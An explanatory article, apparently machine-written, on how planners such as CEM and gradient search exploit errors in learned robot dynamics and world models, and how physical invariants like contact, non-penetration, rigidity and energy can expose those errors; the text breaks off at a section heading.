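# How planners exploit errors in learned dynamics models, and what physical constraints can do about it

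## How does a robot plan with a learned model?

A learned dynamics model is a function, now usually a neural network, that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Engineers fit it to recordings of the system in motion instead of deriving it from the equations of mechanics, as in classical robotics. Before the robot moves, a search program called the planner runs many candidate sequences of actions through the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. The planner may pick a sequence mainly because of an error in the model, such as a prediction that an object will rise with no gripper holding it or that a ball will pass through a wall. Researchers call this model exploitation.

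A robot might need to lift a carton 15 cm off a table with a gripper. The state $s_t$ is a list of numbers that describes the scene at time step $t$: the gripper's position, the gap between its fingers, and the carton's position and speed. The action $a_t$ is the command for that step, such as three velocities for the gripper and one for the fingers. Together they determine the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, but nobody knows $f$ exactly, because it depends on things like the friction between rubber fingers and cardboard. The learned model $\hat f$ approximates it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, which uses recorded triples of state, action and next state and adjusts the network to minimize the squared distance between its prediction and the recorded next state. *Model-based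 Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) calls a model that predicts the next state a forward model. An inverse model infers the action between two successive states.

One prediction covers one step, perhaps a tenth of a second. To reach further ahead, the planner feeds the predicted state back into the model together with the next action, and so on for $H$ steps. The resulting trajectory is a rollout and $H$ is the horizon. With $H = 30$ the rollout covers three seconds, enough to reach down, close the fingers and lift. A cost function $C$ then turns the outcome into a single number, low for good outcomes. For the carton it could be the squared difference between the final height and 15 cm. (Work on reinforcement learning mostly speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Planning is then the problem

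$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} C(\hat s_{H+1}), \qquad \hat s_1 = s_1, \quad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

Only the starting state $s_1$ comes from the real scene. If the model predicts that a sequence leaves the carton at 15 cm, that sequence has a cost of zero, regardless of where the real carton would end up.

### Sampling and gradient descent

A 30-step plan with four numbers per action has 120 numbers, so no planner can try every combination. The simplest search draws action sequences at random and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) calls this random shooting.

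The cross-entropy method (CEM) does this in rounds and uses each round to decide where to sample next. It keeps a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the 120 numbers. In every round it draws $N$ sequences from this bell-shaped distribution, clips them to what the motors can do, rolls each one out in the model and sorts them by predicted cost. The $K$ cheapest form the elite set $E$, and the planner refits the distribution to them:

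$$\mu \leftarrow \text{mean}(E), \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \max\{\text{sd}(E),\ \sigma_{\min}\}.$$

The floor $\sigma_{\min}$ keeps the distribution from shrinking to a point. It is part of the version in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026). In the carton example, most first-round sequences move the gripper through empty air. A few bring it close to the carton or nudge it, and the second round samples around those. After some more rounds, the candidates resemble one another. If the search goes well, the gripper closes its fingers on the carton before lifting it in all of them.

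In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM with 300 sequences per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per search. Their planner returns the final mean, while the planner of Cai and colleagues returns the best-scoring sequence across all rounds. A closely related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those with better scores.

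In CEM, the model's ranking determines both the final plan and where the next round samples. To test how much a single choice of elites matters, Cai and colleagues chose the first round's elites by true cost on a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah, executing every candidate in the simulator, and used the model for everything after that. This lowered the final plan's true cost in all 12 combinations of task and random seed, so one bad ranking at the start can affect the plan several rounds later. Cai and colleagues distinguish this ranking error, where the model ranks sequences higher that do worse in the environment, from search error, where the search misses sequences to which the model gives a lower cost. A longer or better search reduces only search error.

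CEM needs nothing from the model except its predictions. A neural network can supply more, because it is differentiable: along with the predicted height of the carton it yields the slope of that height with respect to each of the 120 numbers. Gradient-based planning uses these slopes. It starts from a random sequence, rolls it out, computes the cost and shifts every action a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the cost,

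$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial C(\hat s_{H+1})}{\partial a_t},$$

and then repeats the rollout with the new actions. By the chain rule each derivative is a product with one factor for every model step between $a_t$ and the end of the rollout. Agrawal and colleagues point out that training on next-state prediction gives no particular reason for these slopes to be well-behaved.

Contact makes this harder. While the gripper is still 10 cm from the carton, small changes in its path don't change the carton's height, so the true slope is zero and gives the search no direction. If the network's slope is not zero there, that slope is an error, and the planner follows it.

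Gradient planning had long done worse than CEM in practice. After Agrawal and colleagues retrained their model on deliberately perturbed data, gradient planning matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. The time saved depends on the set-up, though, because a graphics processor can score all the candidates in a CEM round at once, while gradient steps have to run one after another. Cai and colleagues added two gradient steps for the eight best candidates in each CEM round. Each decision then took 41 milliseconds on one processor, compared with 8 for ordinary CEM with the same nominal budget.

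### From plan to motion

A robot can execute all 30 actions without looking at the scene again, which engineers call open-loop execution. In model predictive control (MPC), it executes only the first few, observes where the gripper and the carton really are, and plans again from there.

MPC is good at correcting drift. If the model predicted the gripper 5 mm too far to the left, the next search starts from the true position. MPC helps less when the planner can exploit the same error again. Suppose the model predicts that the carton rises with the fingers even when they close just beside it. The robot closes its fingers on air, and the camera shows the carton still on the table. The next search may well find the same false lift, because that plan still scores best under the model. On Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target, the CEM planner of Tian and colleagues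 succeeded on 64% of problems with a single search and on 70% with replanning. The planner still failed on 30% of problems with replanning, though some of those failures may have causes other than exploitation.

Replanning also takes computation. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), planning for a four-legged robot that pushes a cube needed at least 16 H200 data-centre processors to run 128 rollouts in parallel in real time, even with only one round of CEM per action. When planning at every step is too slow, researchers use the model beforehand to train a policy, a function that returns an action for any state. The optimiser then searches over the policy's parameters instead of a sequence of actions, and it can exploit the model's errors in the same way.

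### Coordinates, features and pixels

The carton example has so far used physical coordinates as the state. Outside a laboratory or a simulator, a robot seldom has these, but it usually has a camera, so many recent models work on image features. An encoder $\Phi$ turns a camera image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t = \Phi(o_t)$, and the model predicts the next list, $\hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t)$. Agrawal and colleagues use DINO-WM, a model of this kind whose encoder is a ready-made image network that stays frozen while the predictor trains. The goal is then a photograph of the carton at 15 cm, and the cost is the squared distance between the predicted features and those of the photograph. Other models generate future camera frames. Janner lists one such system, visual foresight, among those that plan with CEM. A model that predicts features or frames is usually called a world model.

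How the model represents the scene affects how easily a physically impossible prediction can be caught. If the model predicts coordinates, a few lines of code can flag a carton that rises while the gripper is 20 cm away. If it predicts video, a person can see the error at a glance, but a program must first locate the carton and the gripper in the image. If it predicts a feature vector, the vector may have no entry for the carton's height, which makes the same error much harder to find.

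### One-step error, accumulated error and exploitation

People often run three things together when they say that a model "is inaccurate".

One-step error is the distance between the model's prediction $\hat f(s_t, a_t)$ and the true next state, where the input $s_t$ is a real state. Training minimises this error, and validation error is the same error measured on recordings held out from training.

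Accumulated error is the distance between a rollout and the real trajectory after several steps of the same actions. It differs from one-step error because each prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe how one-step errors can grow in this way until the prediction is useless. How fast they grow depends on the system. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$, and the model enlarges any difference between two input states by at most a factor $L$, then the accumulated error $e_t$ obeys

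$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 mm and the rollout is 30 steps long. With $L = 1$ the bound is 3 cm. With $L = 1.1$ it is about 16 cm, more than the whole lift. With $L = 0.9$ it stays below 1 cm however long the rollout is. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) reports both patterns for networks trained on simple linear systems driven by random actions. The error soon levelled off in stable systems and grew quickly in systems close to instability. The common claim that model errors multiply with every step is therefore not true of all systems.

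In those experiments the actions were random, so the model's errors had no influence on them. Model exploitation begins when a planner uses the model to choose actions. For an arbitrary action sequence, the model may predict a carton position that is too high or too low. For the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, the model tends to underestimate the cost, because a sequence can rank first either by being good or by having its cost underestimated. Agrawal and colleagues measure this effect as the plan's cost in the simulator minus its cost in the model. We can call this gap optimism, and a large positive value means that the plan looked better than it was.

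Tian and colleagues come close to isolating the effect. On a task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door into another room, they executed CEM's current plan after every round. The plan reached the goal in 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. Only the amount of search changed between rounds. The model and horizon stayed the same, so the one-step and accumulated errors on any given sequence did too.

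The effect did not appear in PointMaze, another navigation task, where Tian and colleagues found that CEM on DINO-WM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. Agrawal and colleagues also measured almost no gap for CEM on PointMaze, but a growing one for gradient planning, which they took as a sign that sampling is more robust. The results on Wall suggest that much of that robustness came from the PointMaze task rather than from sampling.

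### Where the term comes from

The older term, "model bias", describes the model but not the optimiser. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) use it in *PILCO*, a method for learning controllers from a few trials, for the assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They credit three papers from 1997. Several functions can pass through a small set of data points, and a method that commits to one of them makes arbitrary predictions wherever a rollout leaves the data. These predictions are "claimed with full confidence".

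In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found that policy training tends to exploit regions where the model has too little data. They explained that testing the model on held-out recordings, the standard guard against overfitting, misses this problem because those recordings come from the same distribution as the training data, while the optimiser moves towards places where data are scarce.

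A month later, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave a widely retold example in *World Models*. They trained a controller inside a learned model of a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever shooting, or that made a fireball vanish as it formed. This is a better example of exploitation than a seemingly more extreme result in the same paper, which came from a nearly deterministic version of the model. A controller trained in that version survived an average of 2,086 time steps there, out of a possible 2,100, but only 193 in the actual game, where random play survives 210. The monsters in that version failed to shoot whatever the controller did, so the high score came from a badly broken model.

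Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, then used "model exploitation" as a set phrase for a failure they tried to prevent by keeping rollouts short and using several models instead of one. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term has no single origin. The verb "exploit" was already used in this sense in 1996, but the phrase became established only after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues. The 2026 paper also defines the term formally: a model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order.

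## Why does a planner find the model's errors?

Any error that lowers a plan's predicted cost also moves that plan up the planner's ranking, so the search collects such errors without any information about where the model is wrong. To see this, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus an error term:

$$\hat C(a) = C(a) - \epsilon(a).$$

Here $\epsilon(a)$ is the plan's optimism. Let $\hat a$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and $a^*$ the candidate with the lowest true cost. Then

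$$0 \;\le\; C(\hat a) - C(a^*) \;\le\; \epsilon(\hat a) - \epsilon(a^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a lower true cost than $a^*$. The right one is $\hat C(\hat a) \le \hat C(a^*)$, written out and rearranged. Neither step uses probability or any fact about the model.

So the model overrates the chosen plan at least as much as it overrates the best one. The middle term is what the robot loses by relying on the model, and it can't exceed the difference between the two errors. An error that all candidates share therefore does no harm here, because a model that underestimates every cost by the same amount still ranks the plans correctly.

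Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, made the corresponding argument about averages. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and the client takes the option with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average out to zero over many repetitions of the analysis, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. They call this the optimizer's curse. The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) amounts to the inequality above. The average of $\epsilon(a^*)$ is zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, and $\epsilon(\hat a)$ is never smaller than $\epsilon(a^*)$.

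For a learned dynamics model, a repetition would mean retraining from new initial weights on new recordings. A robot usually has only one trained model, and the model's errors stay the same from one search to the next.

### How overrated is the best of many plans?

In the carton example, suppose the cost is the number of centimetres by which the carton ends up below 15 cm. Suppose also that every candidate plan would actually lift it to 10 cm, and that the predicted heights scatter around 10 cm with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 cm. A plan picked at random has a predicted height of 10 cm on average. The plan with the lowest predicted cost has an average predicted height of about 11.5 cm when chosen from 10 candidates, about 12.5 cm from 100, and about 13.2 cm from 1,000, but it still lifts the carton only to 10 cm.

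Smith and Winkler put the overestimate at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For a large number of options $n$, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so the overestimate grows slowly. Doubling the 1.5 cm overestimate in the ten-plan case takes about 600 plans.

The robot loses nothing in this example because all the plans are equally good, though its result is worse than the model predicted. It can lose by choosing the wrong plan only when the plans differ in quality, but larger differences also make the best plan easier to identify. With three plans that truly reach 9, 10 and 11 cm and the same 1 cm errors, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 cm. With 3 cm between neighbouring plans, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overestimates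 by 0.07 cm. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Because of a mistake in their simulation, the original paper had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the overestimate seem to shrink much faster than it does as the differences between plans grow.

One remedy is to pull every estimate towards a prior expectation. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, this corrects the predicted height but leaves the plans in the same order, so the robot would still execute the same one.

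Errors in a real search are correlated, because similar action sequences pass through the same network and tend to get similar errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each of which the analyst overrates or underrates with equal probability. The chance that at least one option looks too good is 75% if the errors are independent but 50% if they are always the same, in which case choosing the higher estimate adds no optimism. A full CEM search in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) scores 9,000 sequences. With that many independent errors, the best plan would look 3.8 cm better than it is, but later rounds sample around the best sequences from earlier rounds, so the effective number of independent errors is probably far smaller.

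What matters, then, is how much the error varies across the candidates. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give an exact worst case in terms of this spread, $\sigma_\epsilon$. Suppose a planner keeps the $k$ best-scoring of $N$ candidates. Their true average improvement over the whole set can fall short of the predicted improvement by at most

$$\sigma_\epsilon \sqrt{N/k - 1}.$$

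For a CEM round that keeps 30 of 300 candidates, this bound is three times the spread. If the errors are Gaussian and the plans are equally good, the average shortfall is about 1.7 times the spread, so the worst case is less than twice as large. For the single best of 256 candidates, the worst case is 16 times the spread, compared with about 2.8 times for Gaussian errors. The bound is exact when the errors fall on precisely the plans that the planner selects.

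Bakshi and Bose proved this for rewards learned from human preferences, but the proof uses only each plan's predicted and true scores, so it also applies to errors in the dynamics. In their own experiments, the dynamics were mostly exact and the reward was learned. A simulated arm, with its actions chosen by hard search against a reward learned from human labels, failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs. The policy the search started from opened it in all 10 of its runs.

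### Rare errors

Gaussian errors are a mild case, because a miss of 15 standard deviations practically never happens. A neural network can be accurate on nearly all plans and badly wrong on a few. Suppose that for one candidate in 1,000 the model wrongly predicts a 15 cm lift, while the real carton stays on the table. This raises the average error by 0.15 mm (15 cm / 1,000). The mean squared error is more sensitive to large misses and would rise from 1 to about 1.2 cm² if the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm. Neither increase appears on held-out recordings if the false lift requires actions that nobody recorded.

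A set of $n$ independent candidates contains at least one false lift with probability

$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

The chance that at least one candidate is a false lift is 26% for the 300 candidates of a first CEM round, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A false lift has a predicted cost of zero, so whenever one is present it ranks first or ties for first, ahead of even a plan that really lifts the carton to 14.5 cm.

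CEM can then spread the error through its candidates. Suppose one of the 300 candidates in the first round contains the false lift. CEM keeps the best tenth, so the false lift's share rises from 0.33% of the candidates to 3.3% of the elites. CEM then fits a separate bell curve to each number in the elite plans and draws the next candidates from these curves. The new candidates blend the elites instead of copying them, which destroys some of the false lifts. If half survive the blending, their share of the candidates grows fivefold each round, from 0.33% to 1.7%, 8% and 42%. By then there are more than enough false lifts to fill all 30 elite places, and the search has many rounds left to refine them. If less than a tenth survived each round, the false lift would die out. This suggests that CEM finds errors that cover a wide range of similar plans more readily than errors confined to one exact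 sequence.

Genuine lifts multiply in the same way, and early in a search they often win because most of the differences between candidates are real. Later the candidates become more alike. Once their true costs are nearly equal, as in the example where every plan reached 10 cm, errors account for more of the remaining differences. This may explain a measurement on the Wall task by Tian and colleagues, who executed 50 candidates from single CEM rounds. After 10 rounds, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, 44% did.

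Bakshi and Bose prove a related condition for MPPI, a planner that weights candidate plans by their predicted returns. Making the search more selective raises the expected true return of a plan drawn with those weights if and only if predicted and true returns are positively correlated under the same weights. A model that ranks random plans well can therefore still mislead the planner if it badly ranks the plans with high predicted returns.

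How often a long search goes wrong varies widely. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Of the problems that an intermediate plan solved, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) also found that success on Wall peaked before the search ended. A rule that stopped CEM once the predicted cost levelled off let it run for 29 of the 30 permitted rounds on average, and only 36% of the plans succeeded. The rule stopped the search too late because the predicted cost kept falling after success had peaked.

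The evidence in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) is weaker. Its planner solved the task after four updates with a plan whose predicted cost was 19.7, but failed after eight or twelve updates, even though the predicted cost fell to 10.3. All such reversals came from one of eight scenes, and the paper lists contact effects and later decisions by the controller as other possible causes.

### The gradient of an error

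A gradient planner doesn't have to wait for a random candidate to land on an error, because it can move towards one. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, make this explicit by differentiating the cost formula from the start of this section:

$$-\nabla_a \hat C(a) = -\nabla_a C(a) + \nabla_a \epsilon(a).$$

The left side is the direction in which the planner changes its actions. The first term on the right improves the true result, and the second increases optimism. The planner computes only their sum, so it can't follow the first term without the second.

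While the gripper is still far from the carton, the first term is zero and the whole update increases optimism. The first term also shrinks to zero as the plan approaches a true optimum, so the second term pushes the plan past it. The search stops only where $\nabla_a C = \nabla_a \epsilon$, because any further gain in optimism there would bring an equal loss in real performance.

Even a very small error can have a steep slope. Suppose the carton is in the gripper, so that raising the gripper by 1 mm raises the carton by 1 mm. The model's height error is a sinusoidal ripple that never exceeds 1 mm but repeats every 2 mm of gripper travel. The ripple's slope reaches $\pi$, or about 3.1 mm of predicted height per millimetre of travel. The predicted slope therefore swings between $-2.1$ and $4.1$ around the true value of 1. At some gripper positions, the planner lowers the gripper because the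 model predicts that this will raise the carton. This ripple would hardly affect a planner that only compares plans a few centimetres apart.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient and sampling planners on a simulated navigation task and found almost no difference in how optimistic they were, although one might expect gradient planners to be more so. At a planning horizon of 10 steps, predicted returns exceeded the returns received by between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner. The paper attributes most of this gap to the estimate of returns beyond the horizon, which was deliberately trained to be high. At horizons of 20 and 30 steps, a purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic, by a small margin. Whether gradients make exploitation worse seems to depend on the model and the task.

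### One frozen model, several sources of plans

Liu and colleagues directly measured how optimism grows during gradient search. They used H-JEPA, a three-level world model whose upper levels choose subgoals and whose lowest level supplies motor commands. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze and the model receives a small overhead camera image and the robot's joint readings. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

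The planner's actions were recorded at 720 moments in the task, after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps. The first ten commands of each plan (five at the shortest horizon) were then executed, always from the same simulator state. The error is the squared distance between the image features at the end of this short window and those of the current subgoal, so it has no physical unit.

The executed error was 25.3 with no gradient steps, 23.0 after 10, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Optimism, the executed error minus the predicted error, rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the whole search. The predicted error therefore fell by about 10, from 16.7 to 6.7, while the executed error fell by less than 2. About four fifths of the predicted improvement was model error, and nearly all the real improvement came in the first 10 steps.

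The planner minimised its cost over the full horizon, whereas the test covered only the first few commands. This difference could explain why the executed error stopped falling, since a plan might make little progress at first and more later. It doesn't explain the rise in optimism, which compares prediction and execution over the same few commands.

A second experiment tested whether the same frozen model could still tell good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 saved states, Liu and colleagues collected eight plans from each of three sources and executed them all. One set consisted of the winners of eight separate gradient searches. Another came from recordings that had started in similar states. A generator trained on recordings proposed the last set, given the current state and the goal. (CriticJEPA, the planner that Liu and colleagues go on to build, uses this generator.)

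| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation of predicted and executed error | How often the model picked the best plan (chance: 12.5%) | Executed error of the picked plan | Mean optimism of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model's ranking of recorded actions was informative, though far from reliable. The same model ranked the results of its own gradient search no better than chance. A single figure for how well it ranks plans would therefore be misleading without a description of the plans.

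The correlation of −0.03 may exaggerate the damage. Eight finished searches may produce plans that perform almost equally well when executed, and then even modest model errors would scramble their order. That would not explain the mean optimism of 17.4. The search results were still useful, since the plan the model picked from them had a lower executed error (24.3) than the one it picked from the recordings (30.1). The recordings did worse because their actions matched the starting state but took no account of the goal.

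### Are exploited plans adversarial examples?

In image recognition, an adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised until a classifier gets it wrong. Tian and colleagues show a mosaic of coloured blocks that a standard classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. They compare planning to the search that produced the mosaic, with the action sequence corresponding to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. Boney and colleagues had already treated planning against a learned model as an adversarial attack in 2019. Agrawal and colleagues give a similar account of gradient planning, in which the optimised actions push the world model into feature values that were rare or absent in training.

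The comparison with adversarial attacks fits the broad meaning of the term better than the narrow one. In the best-known attacks, someone starts with a correctly classified photograph and changes it too little for a person to notice. A planner starts from random actions and can change them by any amount. Its final plan also often works. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, CEM with DINO-WM solved 46 problems at some point in the search, and its final plans still solved all 46.

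Another difference is that a person can see at once that the mosaic isn't a cat, whereas the model's prediction for a failed plan can look ordinary. Tian and colleagues compared the predicted final states of exploited plans with the training data. The predicted states lay as close to the training data as real camera frames do in all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube.

The actions often look ordinary too. On Cube, only 3% of them fell outside the range of the training data, and clipping every action to that range did not change the share of solved problems that the final plan lost, which stayed at 16%. On Wall, where the planner relied more on oversized actions, clipping reduced this share from 52% to 37%. The remaining failures came from sequences of individually normal actions whose combined effect the model predicted wrongly.

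A plan allows a check that an image does not, because it contains both a list of actions and a predicted motion. The actions must be able to produce that motion, and real bodies must be able to move that way.

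## Which physical rules do the exploited predictions break?

A carton that rises with no gripper near it breaks a law of mechanics, so a program can reject the prediction without knowing where the real carton would end up. A condition that every real trajectory of a system satisfies is a physical invariant. Some invariants are equations, such as the fixed length of a steel rod, and others are inequalities, such as the rule that solid bodies do not overlap. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, combine several of them into one score for a predicted video $\hat v$. They give each of $K$ invariants a violation degree $\delta_k$, from 0 (satisfied) to 1 (severely violated), and compute

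$$PA(\hat v) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k(\hat v).$$

The score can be computed without a recording of the real outcome, which is useful in planning because nobody has executed most of the plans a planner considers. But because the score is an average, it can stay high despite a decisive error. With five invariants, a rollout that breaks only one of them, by having the carton float to its target, still scores 0.8, so it is safer to check each rule separately.

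### Motion without contact

For a carton of mass $m$ and velocity $v_t$, Newton's second law over one time step is

$$m\,\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t} = m g + \sum_j F_j,$$

where $g$ is the downward acceleration of gravity and each $F_j$ is the force from a body that touches the carton. If nothing touches it, the sum is zero and the carton can only follow the path of a dropped or thrown object. Any other motion is contactless motion. A table does exert a force on the carton, but a table that stays still can only hold the carton up, not lift it.

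The equation also gives the size of the violation. To go from rest to an upward speed of 10 cm/s in 0.1 seconds, a 0.5 kg carton needs an upward push of about 5.4 newtons, and nothing supplies that force when the gripper is 20 cm away.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) applies a related rule to pairs of predictions. When the gripper touches nothing, opening or closing it should affect only the gripper.

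Training permits contactless motion partly because an average of several outcomes minimises squared error. Suppose the camera image can't show whether the fingers have gripped the carton or missed it by a millimetre. In a share $p$ of such recordings the carton rises with the gripper by 1 cm per step, and in the rest it stays on the table. A model that predicts a rise of $y$ centimetres has an expected squared error of

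$$p\,(1-y)^2 + (1-p)\,y^2,$$

which is smallest at $y = p$. With $p = 0.5$ the model predicts half a centimetre per step, and a 30-step plan brings the predicted carton to exactly 15 cm at zero cost. The real carton ends up at either 30 cm or 0 cm, so it misses the target by 15 cm in both cases. The model has estimated the average height correctly, but no real carton moves that way.

A model can also learn a wrong rule that fits the recordings. Recorded cartons move only when a gripper is close, so "the carton follows a nearby gripper" predicts their motion almost as well as "the carton follows a gripper that holds it". The two rules give different predictions only for near misses and failed grasps, which are rare in robot datasets because engineers mostly record successful demonstrations and often filter out the failures. If one recorded lift in 200 fails, a model that always predicts success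 is right for 99.5% of the recorded lifts.

Yang, Shen and colleagues tested for this bias by altering the commands of successful tasks so that the tasks should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, a video world model that takes motor commands, predicted the failure in 48.7% of cases. After further training on mostly successful recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot, it predicted the failure in 23.1% of cases, while its task completion under normal commands rose from 14% to 92%. The drop in predicted failures may be partly because the model rarely predicted success before the extra training, so it had few chances to predict success wrongly. But the 14-billion-parameter version predicted the failure in only 12.8% of cases both before and after the extra training, so the bias did not come from that training alone.

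### Overlapping bodies

Let $\phi$ be the signed distance between the surfaces of two bodies: positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. Let $\lambda$ be the force with which they push each other apart. Rigid bodies obey

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\,\lambda = 0.$$

The first condition rules out interpenetration, a predicted state in which two solid bodies occupy the same space. Under the second, bodies without glue or suction can push each other but not pull. The third allows a contact force only when the distance between the bodies is zero. Friction also depends on the contact force, since a finger that presses with force $\lambda$ can hold up a weight of at most $\mu\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Fingers that don't touch the carton can't press on it, so they can't lift it.

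*FlowHOI* (2026), a paper on generated motions of hands and objects, measures interpenetration by the average depth of the hand's surface points inside the object and by the volume that the hand and object share. A hand that never touches the object scores perfectly on both measures, so the paper also divides the shared volume by the contact area.

A body can pass through another without overlapping it at any predicted time step, an error called tunnelling. In a step of 0.04 seconds, a ball moving at 2 m/s covers 8 cm, enough to pass completely through a thin wall. To detect this, a program has to check the path between the states as well as the states themselves. Tunnelling may help explain why Tian and colleagues found that the predicted end states of failed plans nearly always resembled real ones, since an agent on the far side of a wall looks ordinary even if the model predicted that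 it went through the wall.

Classical motion planners call a separate collision checker to detect motion into obstacles. A learned model has no such checker, as *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) points out, and it accounts for obstacles only to the extent that it predicts no motion into them.

Contact dynamics are hard to learn because they are discontinuous. Suppose a ball flies towards a wall at 1 m/s and bounces back at 0.5 m/s. If it starts a time step just too far away to reach the wall, its next velocity is 1 m/s towards the wall, but if it starts slightly closer, its next velocity is 0.5 m/s away from the wall. The true next velocity jumps by 1.5 m/s, while an ordinary neural network is continuous and must pass through every value in between. Its error therefore reaches at least half the jump, or 0.75 m/s, on one side or the other.

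More data can narrow the affected zone but can't remove this error. A planner can steer the ball into the zone, where the model might predict a velocity of 0.3 m/s towards the wall after a collision that should have reversed the ball's motion. A few such steps put the ball inside the wall. Recordings contain almost no overlapping bodies, so the model's predictions from that point on are arbitrary.

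### Shape, energy and permanence

Any two points $i$ and $j$ on a rigid body keep their distance:

$$\|x_i(t)-x_j(t)\| = \|x_i(0)-x_j(0)\|.$$

A rigid link keeps its shape as it moves, so a single rotation and a single shift must account for the movement of all its points. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect bent or stretched robot arms in generated videos. It tracks points on each link of the arm, finds the rotation and shift that fit them best, and divides the remaining displacement by the length of the link. A point on a 30 cm link that ends up 1.5 cm from its fitted position scores 0.05.

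Squared error on individual points contains no term for the distances between them, and averaging over possible motions can shrink the predicted body. If a screwdriver is equally likely to have turned about its axis by an angle $\theta$ in either direction, averaging multiplies each surface point's distance from the axis by $\cos\theta$. At 45 degrees, the predicted shaft is 29% too thin.

*GPWM* (Ren, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) shows predictions from two models, PointWorld and PhysCtrl, in which a screwdriver becomes thinner while a robot hand turns it. Both models let every point move freely. PhysCtrl draws sample trajectories instead of predicting an average, so averaging can't be the whole explanation for the thinning. On this recording, both models had a lower average position error than the GPWM model, which keeps the screwdriver rigid by construction. A prediction can therefore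 be closer to the recorded positions on average than another prediction and still break a physical rule that the other obeys.

Energy obeys an inequality. Let $E_t$ be the total mechanical energy, made up of the energy of motion, of height and of any stretched springs, and let $W_t$ be the work that the motors do during the step. Then

$$E_{t+1} - E_t \le W_t,$$

because friction and impacts can only turn mechanical energy into heat. A ball dropped from rest, for example, can't bounce higher than its starting point.

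Squared error penalises a predicted speed that is 1% too high as much as one that is 1% too low, but the two errors have different effects in a rollout. Over 100 steps, an excess of 1% per step multiplies the speed by 2.7 and the kinetic energy by 7.3, while a shortfall of 1% per step leaves 37% of the speed and 13% of the kinetic energy. If a task requires height or speed, the planner will favour actions for which the model predicts too much speed.

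Permanence means that objects do not appear, vanish or jump. If $n_t$ is the number of objects and $v_{\max}$ the highest speed that any of them can reach,

$$n_{t+1} = n_t, \qquad \|x_{t+1}-x_t\| \le v_{\max}\,\Delta t.$$

The carton can vanish in a video model's predictions, but not in those of a model that predicts coordinates, where the carton has its own entries in the state. A 20 by 20 pixel carton makes up 0.6% of a 256 by 256 image, so losing it adds little to an error averaged over all pixels. When the gripper hides the carton, the current image doesn't show that it exists, so the model has to carry that information forward from earlier frames. In *MiraBench*, annotators found severe errors in 87.5% of the DreamDojo-14B videos rated for fully hidden objects.

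### An early study of exploited contact

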